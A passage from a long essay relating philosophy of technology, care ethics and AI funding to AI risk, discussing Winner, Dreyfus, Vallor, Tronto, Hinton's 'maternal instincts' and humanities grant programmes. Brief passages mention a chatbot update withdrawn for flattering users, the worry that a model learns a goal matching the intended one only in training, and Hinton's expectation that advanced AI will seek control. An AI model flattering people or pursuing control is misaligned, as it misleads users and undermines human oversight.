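Winner's best example of the first kind is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. The machine was expensive and suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted this. His more famous example is weaker. He wrote that Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep buses, and so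 poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beach, but the sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the parkways banned buses anyway.

An AI system can settle a political question in the same way as the harvester. Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores claims but can't explain its scores. Legislators might have debated whether claimants deserve reasons for decisions about their claims. Instead, the purchasing department has decided, probably without noticing, that claimants won't get them, because officials can't explain scores they don't understand. This would be true even if the software were perfectly accurate.

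Winner's example of an inherently political technology was the atomic bomb, which he thought requires a strict chain of command. Very large AI models arguably fit the weaker version of his claim. Training one takes data centres that only a few companies and governments can afford, so the technology suits concentrated control. Models that anyone can download loosen that control, although training them still took a data centre.

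### Ihde and Verbeek on perception and choice

The American philosopher Don Ihde classified the relations people have with their tools. We look through some tools, such as glasses, and read others, such as thermometers. We deal with some almost as if they were other people, and we forget about others, such as central heating, while they work. Each tool makes some things easier to perceive and others harder. A telescope, for example, enlarges the moon but hides the night sky around it.

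The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended this account to moral choices. Ultrasound shows a fetus as a separate individual and a possible patient, and it can reveal signs of disease early enough for an abortion. Expectant parents therefore face a decision their grandparents never did, and they can't avoid it by refusing the scan, because refusing is now a choice too.

Suppose a manager stops attending meetings and reads AI summaries instead. The summaries list each decision and who agreed to do what, but leave out the silence that followed when someone proposed the new deadline. Even with more accurate summaries, after a few months she would think of her staff as decisive or indecisive according to how well their remarks can be summarised, and some of them would have begun to speak with the summary in mind.

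This is a problem for alignment because, if using a system changes what people value, it is unclear whether the system should fit their old values or their new ones. It helped to produce the new ones, so satisfying them is weak evidence that it served its users well. Analytic philosophers have noticed a similar problem. L. A. Paul, a guest speaker at the Center for AI Safety's fellowship, wrote *Transformative Experience* (2014) about choices, such as having a child, that change the preferences by which you would judge them. But people generally know when they are about to have a child, whereas the manager never decided to think about her staff differently.

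### Feenberg on designs that people can contest

Andrew Feenberg studied with Herbert Marcuse of the Frankfurt School but rejects the pessimism of much earlier writing about technology. He observes that several designs will usually meet the technical requirements of a job, so the choice among them depends partly on who has influence at the time. Engineers then write the chosen design into standards and training, and later generations take it for a purely technical matter. Feenberg calls these settled choices technical codes, or design codes, and thinks the people who live with them can reopen them.

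He gives the example of steamboat boilers, which exploded and killed people in America for decades while owners resisted regulation. Congress imposed effective rules in 1852. Safer boilers cost more, but engineers soon came to see the safety features as part of what a boiler is rather than as a political imposition.

Chatbots have design codes too. Developers train them partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate pleasing answers highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them, and the company admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A seemingly technical measure of quality had favoured the company's interest in pleasing its customers. The episode also partly supports Feenberg's optimism. Users' complaints got the update withdrawn, but users had no say in whether the company should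 go on training its models on ratings.

### Dreyfus's argument about rules and bodies

Hubert Dreyfus, a Heideggerian, made this tradition's most specific predictions about AI. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the US military and one of the first institutions to back AI research, hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there. Brey (2001) says that RAND wanted him to evaluate its AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

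Newell and Simon practised what became known as symbolic AI, in which programs represent facts as symbols and manipulate them by explicit rules. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that people don't think this way. Someone betting on a horse race might check the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss one that matters. Adding a rule to pick out the relevant facts only postpones the problem, because that rule needs its own rule of relevance. People avoid this regress by keeping many possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining each one.

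Language raised a related difficulty, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are just as uncertain. A computer that needs every term to be definite would have to fix the meanings of the surrounding words before it could fix the meaning of any one. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He put ordinary language in the one he called "totally intractable" for digital computers, and his table listed no programs for that area.

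In 1965 Dreyfus mentioned the body only in a footnote, where he declined to defend the idea that intelligence depends on it. By 1972, in *What Computers Can't Do*, he had made the body central to his argument, drawing on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone learning to drive or dance follows rules at first, slowly and awkwardly, and then hands control over to the body. Dreyfus argued that the learner has by then acquired a flexible readiness that applies to situations no rule described, and is not simply following the same rules unconsciously. Perception works similarly. If you expect water and get a mouthful of milk, for a moment you taste neither, because you need some expectation of the whole to make sense of the sensation. Dreyfus concluded that pattern recognition is a bodily skill underlying all intelligent behaviour, and so artificial intelligence would require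 an artificial body.

AI researchers were furious with Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a rebuttal, excerpted in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complaining that Dreyfus got almost all his facts wrong and said some programs were impossible when a beginner could write them. A legend spread that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced it to a sentence in his RAND report about one program that had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. Dreyfus himself lost to an MIT chess program in 1967. His critics had some basis for the legend, because although he had allowed that computers could play chess in principle, he also listed it among the "uncomputable" games.

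By the 1980s symbolic AI was in serious trouble because, as Dreyfus had argued, its researchers couldn't write down common sense. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus called it a degenerating research programme, one that keeps running into unforeseen difficulties. Terry Winograd, who had written one of its most admired programs, lost faith and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. Dreyfus deserves credit for the diagnosis, and he influenced a few researchers, including Philip Agre, but crediting him with bringing symbolic AI down would be too generous. The programs' failures were plain to see, and in 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill had reached a similarly bleak verdict without drawing on phenomenology. His reason was that the number of combinations to search grew explosively.

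### Dreyfus's record after language models

| Dreyfus's claim | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules can't capture skilled understanding (1965, 1972) | Mostly right: hand-written rules lost to systems that learn from examples |
| Ordinary language is intractable for digital computers (1965) | Wrong |
| Further progress in transcribing ordinary speech is unlikely (1972) | Wrong |
| Intelligent behaviour requires a body (1972) | Wrong about conversation and much abstract work; still disputed for intelligence as a whole |

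Understanding a word requires knowing its context, and understanding the context requires knowing the words. A language model escapes this circle in a way that Dreyfus didn't foresee. It represents each word as a long list of numbers that at first blends the word's possible uses. At each layer, the model compares the word with those before it, gives more weight to the relevant ones and adjusts the numbers. The numbers for "bank" gradually shift towards the money or river meaning, and the model doesn't have to settle any one word before the others. It learns the rules of relevance from text, without anyone writing them.

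Dreyfus's defenders can fairly say that he asked for neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. In 1965 he quoted the engineer Claude Shannon, who imagined a computer that worked with patterns and "vague similarities" and whose separate parts did nothing easy to describe. That describes a neural network fairly well. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that a language model's skill is like that of Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story whose skill with a blade no list of if-then rules could fully capture. But Dreyfus expected Shannon's machine to be something other than a digital computer. He knew that a digital computer could simulate a brain in principle but dismissed the idea as impossible in practice. He was right about how the machine would have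 to work, but neural networks do run on digital computers.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus took neural networks seriously in 1988, though they thought the networks might just be getting a "deserved chance to fail". They asked how a network could correctly match new cases to the ones it was trained on. If it gave an unexpected answer, it might have been following a different rule from its designer's all along, one that gave the same answers on every training example. They thought a network would need humanlike needs, emotions and a vulnerable body to generalise as people do. Language models have none of these and have done much better than this view would suggest. But the brothers had described, decades early, a problem that now worries alignment researchers, who fear that a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

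Another defence of Dreyfus's critique is that language models rely on know-how that people gained through their bodies. Martin and Williams develop this argument from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave extra credit to moves that had worked in them, so it used know-how that the players could never have put into rules. Models like ChatGPT draw on human writing in much the same way, and people who have burned their hands wrote most of what the models learned about heat. Martin and Williams accept that this goes beyond anything Dreyfus had considered and that he would have needed to revise his critique. Some machines also rely much less on human know-how. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess after learning only from games against itself. A defender could reply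 that chess, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules, a distinction Dreyfus drew himself.

Other defenders say that the models talk without understanding. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports an argument by Pinell, who follows the hermeneutic philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, that language models haven't really acquired language because they lack a world, genuine understanding, a community and a historical tradition. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses Heidegger to argue that false statements are a structural result of modelling relations between words without any stake in the world. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that the models avoid the problem of relying on rules but have another, because they calculate relevance without ever caring about anything.

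Dreyfus opened his 1965 report by setting aside whether robots could be conscious or fall in love, and asked what a digital computer could be programmed to do. He criticised other philosophers for failing to ask that modest question. Defenders of Dreyfus who now say that the machine performs the task without truly understanding it may be right, but they have returned to the debate he was trying to leave. Performance matters more for AI risk, because a system that writes a convincing fraudulent email does the same damage whether or not it understands fraud.

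The body may still matter for physical work. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) counts current language models as disembodied but notes that newer robot models learn from real movements as well as images and text. If these robots acquire common sense that language models lack, Dreyfus's argument will look stronger. But they will also be digitally controlled metal arms, which he thought inadequate. He used ping-pong as an example and thought the outlook unpromising. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human players.

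### Vallor's mirror

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh who used to work at Google, compares AI systems to mirrors that reflect the records people have left behind. A mirror shows a face without having one, and it shows only what is in front of it. Models likewise overrepresent people who wrote a lot, in languages with plenty of text online. If employers and courts use these reflections to make decisions, past choices will influence new ones. For instance, a hiring model trained on a firm's previous choices will tend to favour the sort of person the firm already hired.

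Vallor's larger worry is that people will lose practice at making their own judgments. She thinks people acquire good judgment the way they acquire other skills, by making decisions and living with the results. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to apologise to her sister may get a better apology than she would have written, but she misses a chance to learn how. Vallor objects to talk of AI as a future superior mind because it encourages people to give up abilities they would need to govern the technology.

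The mirror is a good image for a model trained only to imitate text. It is less apt for systems that developers also reward for solving problems, since these can find methods no one has recorded. AlphaZero, for example, learned without imitating human players. Her argument about practice doesn't depend on the image, and it gets stronger as machines improve, because people have less reason to do the work themselves.

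### Whether these accounts can rank risks

These philosophers describe a condition that affects nearly everyone, but they rarely say how likely it is to get worse, by how much, or what a grant would change. A funder with $10 million could read all of them and still not know where to send the money. The funder also has a good reason to put extinction first, because it is irreversible, while people can rebuild a city or relearn a skill.

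Heidegger is the easiest to criticise. He did once rank dangers, saying in a 1955 speech that purely calculative thinking threatened people more than a third world war did, but he gave no reason that would persuade someone who expected to die in the war. In 1949 he had said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in the gas chambers. Heidegger had joined the Nazi party in 1933, which makes the remark harder still to read, but it would be a terrible guide to priorities whoever had made it, because it gives no basis for deciding which of the two to stop first.

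The objection is much weaker against the others. Winner's tomato growers and Feenberg's boiler explosions can be counted, and Vallor's claim about lost skills can be tested. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. When they later worked without it, the figure was 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed, but the doctors could well have lost some skill in a few months.

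Analysts can use estimates like this directly to calculate catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewers at an AI company catch 80% of dangerous faults in new models, but only 60% after several years of letting other AI systems make the first check. The chance that they miss a given fault has doubled, from 20% to 40%, with no change in the models themselves. An analyst who treated the reviewers' skill as fixed would overlook this increase.

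## The feminist case that AI risk is a matter of dependence and relationships

Suppose a hospital has used an AI system to set drug doses for ten years when its makers find a dangerous fault. The system does nothing to prevent a shutdown, but the doctors who could work out doses by hand have retired, and patients will die if it stops. The system meets the goal of philosophers who design agents that accept being switched off, but the hospital depends on it too much to switch it off.

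Feminist philosophers have written about dependence since the 1980s, mostly about infants, patients and the women who looked after them. Applied to AI, their argument is that people are in danger when they need an AI system, can't easily leave it and have no say in how it treats them. The danger is greater if the system has bad goals, but also if its owner doubles the price.

### Care ethics from Gilligan to Tronto

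Care ethics grew out of a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg of Harvard ranked people's moral reasoning in six stages, with impartial principles of justice at the top, and based the scale on a long study of 84 boys. In one of his test stories, a man named Heinz has a wife who will die without a drug he can't afford, and the druggist won't lower the price. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, compared two eleven-year-olds' answers in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Jake says Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy says he shouldn't, because he might go to prison and his wife might get ill again with nobody to help her, and she suggests talking it over with the druggist. Jake scores higher on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, taking it for granted that Heinz should act and working out how he could do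 so without damaging the relationships his wife relied on.

Gilligan associated this way of reasoning with women, but when Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde reviewed the research in 2000, they found only small differences between the sexes. Gilligan's criticism of the scale still holds, because a test can undervalue a way of reasoning regardless of who uses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits her and the philosopher Nel Noddings with setting up the "voice of care" as a rival to the "justice perspective" of liberal rights theory.

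Noddings made the caring relation the basis of ethics in *Caring* (1984). Her model is a parent who hears a baby cry. In a passage reproduced in Thompson Rivers University's *Feminist Ethics*, the parent shares the feeling that something is wrong and comforts the child before trying to analyse the problem. Noddings also held that caring is incomplete until the other person responds to it, so a parent who follows every rule has not yet succeeded if the child feels ignored.

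The political scientist Joan Tronto extended the concept of care beyond childcare. She and Berenice Fisher defined it as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. This definition includes nursing, mending a roof and cleaning a river, and is broad enough that it is unclear what it excludes. In *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010), Tronto divides care into four phases. She added a fifth, "caring with", in her book *Caring Democracy* (2013).

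| Phase | What happens | Virtue |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness |
| Caring for | Someone takes responsibility for meeting it | Responsibility |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence |
| Care-receiving | The recipient responds, and others learn whether the care met the need | Responsiveness |
| Caring with | Citizens share out caring work fairly, and can rely on one another to do it | Solidarity and trust |

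People acquire these virtues by practice. Workers in women's shelters are more likely to spot abuse elsewhere, according to Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, because the job has taught them to look for it. Different people can also carry out different phases of care. In a nursing home, managers might decide what residents need while badly paid assistants provide the hands-on care. Tronto points out that we have everyday names for care givers and care receivers but none for the people who are supposed to notice needs and take responsibility, so the assistants tend to get the blame when care is poor.

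### Who notices a danger

Feminist philosophers of science argue more generally that what people notice depends on where they stand. Donna Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from no particular position the "god trick". In "Situated Knowledges" (1988), she argued that every observer has a partial view, and that observers get closer to objectivity by admitting this and comparing what they see. She also rejected relativism, because somebody who treats all views as equally good is likewise pretending to have no particular position.

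Standpoint theorists hold that people with little power often understand a social arrangement better than the people at the top, because they have to. A maid needs to know her employer's moods and habits, while the employer can get by without knowing hers. Being poor or female isn't enough to give someone a standpoint in this sense, which takes work to achieve. Sandra Harding, a leading standpoint theorist, concluded that researchers should start from the lives of people at the bottom and examine their own assumptions as strictly as their data. She called this "strong objectivity".

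Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software didn't register her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. In their 2018 paper, the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini's position explains why she looked into this, but other people were persuaded by a table of error rates that anyone could check.

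The argument is harder to extend to catastrophe. Nobody has lived under a hostile superintelligence, so no group can warn about one from experience. A standpoint theorist could reply that people who have lived under institutions they couldn't question or leave know something about power that well-paid researchers may not. That seems right if people lose control gradually, through institutions, but such knowledge is much less help in deciding whether a particular training method will produce a deceptive model.

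### Birhane's relational ethics and *Feminist AI*

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane has done the most to apply these ideas to machine learning. *Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane 2021) contrasts two traditions. In the rational tradition, which she traces through Descartes and Newton, a detached observer looks for stable, general truths. In the relational tradition, people become who they are and learn what they know through others. Her sources for it include Black feminist thought, the southern African philosophy of ubuntu, and a school of cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together. She admits that the boundary between the traditions is fuzzy and cites Harding's strong objectivity as bridging it.

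Birhane wants researchers to start with the people an algorithm affects most. When a face-recognition system fails on dark skin, engineers usually try to improve the training data. Birhane would first ask what the system is for, because greater accuracy may leave residents worse off if the police use it to watch a poor neighbourhood. She also asks researchers to understand a pattern before using it to make predictions, and to treat fairness as something that changes with a society.

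Birhane's criticism of Bayesian statistics is less convincing. She says Bayesian models tend to amplify stereotypes, and quotes the science writer John Horgan's warning that evidence will only confirm your beliefs unless you look hard for other explanations. But this is a warning about careless users. Suppose an analyst learns that police made more arrests in district A than in district B, and concludes that A probably has more crime. Residents could tell her that police patrol A much more heavily, so A would probably have more arrests even if it had no more crime. By Bayes' theorem, she should then give the arrest record little weight, just as she should discount agreement among philosophers whom donors hired for their views. She can make this correction within Bayesian statistics, but she needs the residents to tell her about the patrols, so Birhane's advice about whom to ask is useful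 to Bayesians too.

Birhane declines to offer a list of solutions and acknowledges a difficulty in her own approach. Harms from algorithms are often indirect, so they may be invisible to both the designers and the affected communities. Job applicants, for example, usually don't know when a program has screened them out.

*Feminist AI* (2023), a collection edited by Jude Browne, Stephen Cave, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, shows how varied this work has become. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the book's 21 chapters cover subjects from predictive policing to a programming language for children. The editors apply the idea of situated knowledge to themselves, noting that all four work in the Global North and three are white. In her review, Johnson (2025) singles out Judy Wajcman and Erin Young's argument that there is no objective measure of fairness for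 engineers to aim at.

None of the chapter titles mentions extinction or loss of control. Lauren Wilcox's chapter on autonomous weapons comes closest to these topics. The US military says it can limit the harm these weapons do by keeping a human "in the loop", and Wilcox asks who counts as human in that promise, given the history of race and empire behind it. AI safety researchers, who also rely heavily on human oversight, could usefully ask the same question about their own overseers. But there is little here about how to prevent an AI takeover.

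### A companion chatbot for a lonely widow

Ruth is 84 and lives alone. Her hips are bad, most of her friends have died, and her son lives two hours away. The local council offers her a chatbot that talks to her in the evenings, remembers her stories and reminds her to take her pills. She likes it very much.

An analyst who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences would begin with that fact. Suppose, using invented figures, that the council has £60,000. It can give 400 people a chatbot at £150 each, or arrange weekly visits from a person for 100 people at £600 each. Each chatbot raises its user's rating of her evenings by two points out of ten, and each visitor raises it by four. The chatbots then produce 800 points of improvement and the visits 400. An analyst who reasons this way respects Ruth's judgment about her own life. She also counts the 300 people who would get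 nothing if the council paid for visits, and who are easy to forget when thinking about Ruth.

Tronto's phase of caring about requires someone to notice what Ruth needs. The council may have settled on conversation because that is what the company sells, while Ruth might prefer a lift to her old choir. Designers may not have asked people like her. *Digital Ageism, Algorithmic Bias and Feminist Critical Theory*, a chapter by Nyrup, Chu and Falco in *Feminist AI*, describes how few older people are on the teams that build these systems.

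Responsibility for caring for someone can shift without anyone deciding that it should. Ruth's son rings less often now that she has company. The council sees good satisfaction scores and reduces her home help. *AI in care*, by Hamblin, Wright and Whitfield, describes how British governments present AI as a solution to unmet care needs and poor pay in England, and how this neglects the workers who have to make the technology function.

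Care-giving raises the question of competence. The chatbot may be excellent company for Ruth and still not detect that she has lost weight or has no food in the fridge.

The two analyses seem closest on care-receiving, since both involve asking Ruth what she thinks. But Tronto distinguishes care from customer satisfaction. Customers are supposed to be independent, well informed and able to go elsewhere, and people who need care often aren't. She mentions a survey of nursing that only patients could fill in, although their families might have noticed just as much. The council also can't tell from Ruth's rating whether she has lowered her expectations, and a chatbot will satisfy her more easily if she has stopped hoping for visitors.

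The care ethicists Noddings, Tronto and Eva Feder Kittay hold that an action counts as caring only if the recipient recognises it as such. Pip Seton Bennett disagrees, and a patient with dementia who mistakes her nurse for a burglar does seem to be receiving care. Neither view implies that feeling cared for is enough to be cared for, so both sides can deny that the chatbot cares for Ruth without calling her foolish for enjoying it.

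The last phase, caring with, concerns the terms on which care is given and received. Ruth can't see what the company does with her stories. Hannah Zeavin, a historian of teletherapy, notes in a piece for the AI Now Institute that the more people use a platform for care, the more data it collects, and that their consent is often poorly informed. *Caring is Connecting* (2023) argues that calling surveillance "caregiving" makes people less worried about it, as with Alexa Together, a service Amazon sold to families of older people. A company can also change or withdraw its product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored the model, but only for paying customers.

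A preference analyst could include most of this in the sum. If chatbots led families to ring less often, at a cost of 1.5 points per person, the 400 chatbots would produce only 200 points, fewer than the visits. But the analyst has to know to look for the loss, and the phases help with that. Finding out whether the loss is real takes evidence that neither method provides. In a four-week trial with 981 people, which Cathy Fang and colleagues reported in 2025, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the use.

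The question of who decides is the part of care ethics that is hardest to include in the sum. Ruth, her son and the home help could agree on every number and still object that the council never asked them. Care ethics has a corresponding weakness, which is that the phases don't give the council a way to weigh Ruth's needs against those of someone on the waiting list.

### "Maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, also thinks of AI risk as a matter of relationships. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* that Hinton proposed giving advanced AI "maternal instincts" at a conference in August 2025. He expects such systems to seek more control and doubts that people can keep them submissive. He knows of only one case in which a more intelligent being serves the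 needs of a less intelligent one, that of a mother and her baby. He has since said that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother.

TechCentral.ie called Hinton's maternal metaphor sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and means self-sacrifice. Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asked whether a maternal instinct exists. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has shown how much human mothers' commitment depends on circumstances, including whether other people help. If that is right, Hinton's one reassuring example, that of mothers, is less reliable than he needs.

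Feminists were arguing about this well before Hinton. Tronto (1987), in *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, wanted to separate care from womanhood, partly because people who think women are naturally caring readily leave the work to them. The legal scholar Carrie Menkel-Meadow (1996), in *Politics and Morality of an Ethic of Care*, was reluctant to separate the two. The dispute now extends to chatbots. The Fuller Project complains that they reproduce the old expectation that women be always available, while the nurses and carers who do the same work in person stay underpaid.

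Sara Ruddick's *Maternal Thinking* (1989) offers a more useful response. It treats mothering as work that men can do too, and part of that work is helping a child grow up, whereas the humans in Hinton's analogy remain babies permanently. An AI mother in Ruddick's sense would have to make people less dependent on it, which is close to the opposite of what most companies want from a product. Tronto would probably object most to the line about firing, because she thinks people who receive care need some way to challenge it and fears a carer nobody can dismiss.

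Hinton can fairly answer that he is imagining a machine people couldn't dismiss even if they wanted to, and that such a machine had better care about them. But he has said he doesn't know how to build an instinct to care, and feminist critics can reasonably ask why anyone should accept the situation that makes it necessary.

### Strangers, future people and Tronto's democratic reply

Critics of care ethics have long worried that it neglects people outside the carer's own relationships. Noddings wrote in 1984 that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete the caring relation with them without abandoning people closer to her. Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child leads to almost the opposite conclusion. Noddings later gave more weight to concern for distant people, and other care ethicists, such as Virginia Held, keep principles of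 justice for strangers. Still, the caring relation alone doesn't provide a rule for choosing between Ruth and a child with malaria.

Tronto accepts that care always risks parochialism, a preference for those who are close, and paternalism, in which carers assume they know best. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and a founder of the Civic AI project, notes in a speech that draws on Tronto's work that colonial governments also said they were looking after people.

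She replies that care requires democratic politics. People disagree about needs, and needs change, so every caring institution should have a place where carers and recipients can argue about them. Home-care aides, for example, work alone in separate houses, so she wants employers to pay them to meet, compare notes and influence the rules they work under. In a chapter translated as *Redefiniendo la democracia como resolución de conflictos sobre responsabilidades de cuidado*, she describes democracy itself as a way of settling disputes about who is responsible for care. Parra Jounou and Tronto (2024) treat the shortage of care and the shortage of democracy as two aspects of the same problem.

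This is a good answer to paternalism. Ruth, her son and the home help would all have a say before the council bought anything. It isn't foolproof. Tronto acknowledges that other people can manipulate the needs that disadvantaged people express, and a chatbot that talks to Ruth every evening is well placed to do so. The answer also covers strangers within a country, since voters can decide to pay for the care of people they will never meet. It covers people in other countries much less well, because a user in Nairobi who depends on a Californian company's model has no vote on how the company runs it.

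Future people are the hardest case. Tronto's definition of care includes keeping the world in repair, so it gives us a reason not to leave our descendants a ruined one. But people born in 2200 can't tell us whether we met their needs, as the care-receiving phase requires. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner still has to guess what they would say, and Tronto's account gives no way to decide how much future people's interests should count against Ruth's.

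Tronto therefore doesn't rank malaria against AI for a donor with $10 million to divide between them. She would be more likely to ask why the donor gets to decide. In *Caring Democracy* she describes several "passes" that excuse people from their share of responsibility for care. One is charity, which lets the rich choose whom to help and consider their duty done. Donors who fund work on AI risk could answer that no electorate has offered to spend much on preventing human extinction, and that most of the people who would benefit can't vote for it.

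## The case that the traditions have separate funders

Some observers conclude that the donors behind AI risk research never excluded anybody. In their view, two communities developed with different concerns, journals and funders, and each funder paid for work that served its own purpose. The Ford Foundation, for example, exists to reduce poverty and injustice, and nobody criticizes it for neglecting decision theory. A care ethicist who wants a grant to study AI could apply to the Mellon Foundation, a British research council or a coalition of American foundations that has promised $500 million, and she has no particular reason to apply to Coefficient Giving.

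The other money certainly exists. It is less clear how much of it pays for philosophy.

### Who pays for humanistic work on AI

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | December 2015 | £10 million over ten years | Long-term opportunities and challenges of AI |
| Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) | 2022 | £15.9 million over six years | Arts and humanities research on responsible AI |
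| Humanity AI | October 2025 | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work and security |
| Schmidt Sciences' humanities programme | December 2025 | $11 million | AI tools for history, literature, archaeology and similar subjects |

Humanity AI is by far the largest of these. Its ten founders include the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations and the Omidyar Network. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, each has agreed to make grants in at least one of the five areas, and a pooled fund makes additional grants. The foundations don't say how much they would have spent on these subjects anyway, so the $500 million may not all be new money.

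The pooled fund made its first grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which works to hold AI companies and governments accountable, and for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute. Eight other organisations received the same amount, among them a journalism centre and the Council on Foreign Relations. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that will begin with discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence AI. Ford and MacArthur were also among the foundations that gave DAIR $3.7 million when it opened in December 2021.

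Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports a different kind of humanities research. It awarded $11 million to as many as 23 teams (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). One will use imaging to read papyrus scrolls too fragile to unroll, which could recover lost works of Epicurean philosophy. Another will train small language models on writing from particular periods and see which later texts they predict poorly. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* excludes projects mainly about the history or critique of AI, and research on its ethics, policy or governance, though later rounds may cover them.

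Through the Leverhulme Centre, an old British charity with no stake in the dispute supported both communities at once. In its announcement of the centre, the University of Cambridge (2015) asked what it would mean for people if machines became much more intelligent than them, which is the AI safety community's question. The philosopher Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani were to lead the centre from Cambridge. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names Nick Bostrom as head of the Oxford branch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, as head of the Berkeley branch. But Stephen Cave, who went on to direct the centre, co-edited *Feminist AI*.

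BRAID, which the Arts and Humanities Research Council funds, is the best example of public money for philosophy of technology. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger direct it from Edinburgh, according to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*. However, its grants have gone well beyond philosophy. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* describes £2.4 million of fellowships for specialists in subjects such as data ethics, copyright law and digital design. Another £3.5 million went to three projects on live music, the arts and the environment, according to UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*.

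Smaller programmes are also open to critics of the industry. The European AI & Society Fund's *New €2m Building Narrative Power funding and learning programme* offers up to €150,000 to organisations that want to counter the technology companies' account of AI. The Mellon Foundation invited American universities to compete for awards of $250,000 to $500,000 lasting up to four years. If FundMyArt's *2026 Higher Learning Program Open Call for Concepts* copies the call correctly, one theme, very well suited to phenomenologists, is whether people are surrendering human capacities to machines or just redefining intelligence, as they have before.

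### How far the sums compare

Humanity AI's $500 million covers school policy, workers' rights and the arts, while the money Open Philanthropy recommended for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) covers only that institute. The first amount is 28 times the second, but they differ too much in scope for the ratio to be useful.

Comparing whole programmes makes more sense. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. That is roughly $100 million a year, the same as Humanity AI's promised average. The match is partly luck, because Coefficient Giving had already made its grants, while Humanity AI's ten funders had mostly just announced theirs. Coefficient Giving is also not the only donor to AI risk work. Still, it is hard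 to argue that critics of the industry lack wealthy funders.

The academic programmes are also similar in size. GPI received about $2.5 million a year, the Leverhulme Centre about $1.5 million, and BRAID about £2.65 million (roughly $3.5 million). But GPI also funded economists and psychologists, and BRAID also funds lawyers and designers, so without a breakdown by discipline these totals don't show which side spent more on philosophers.

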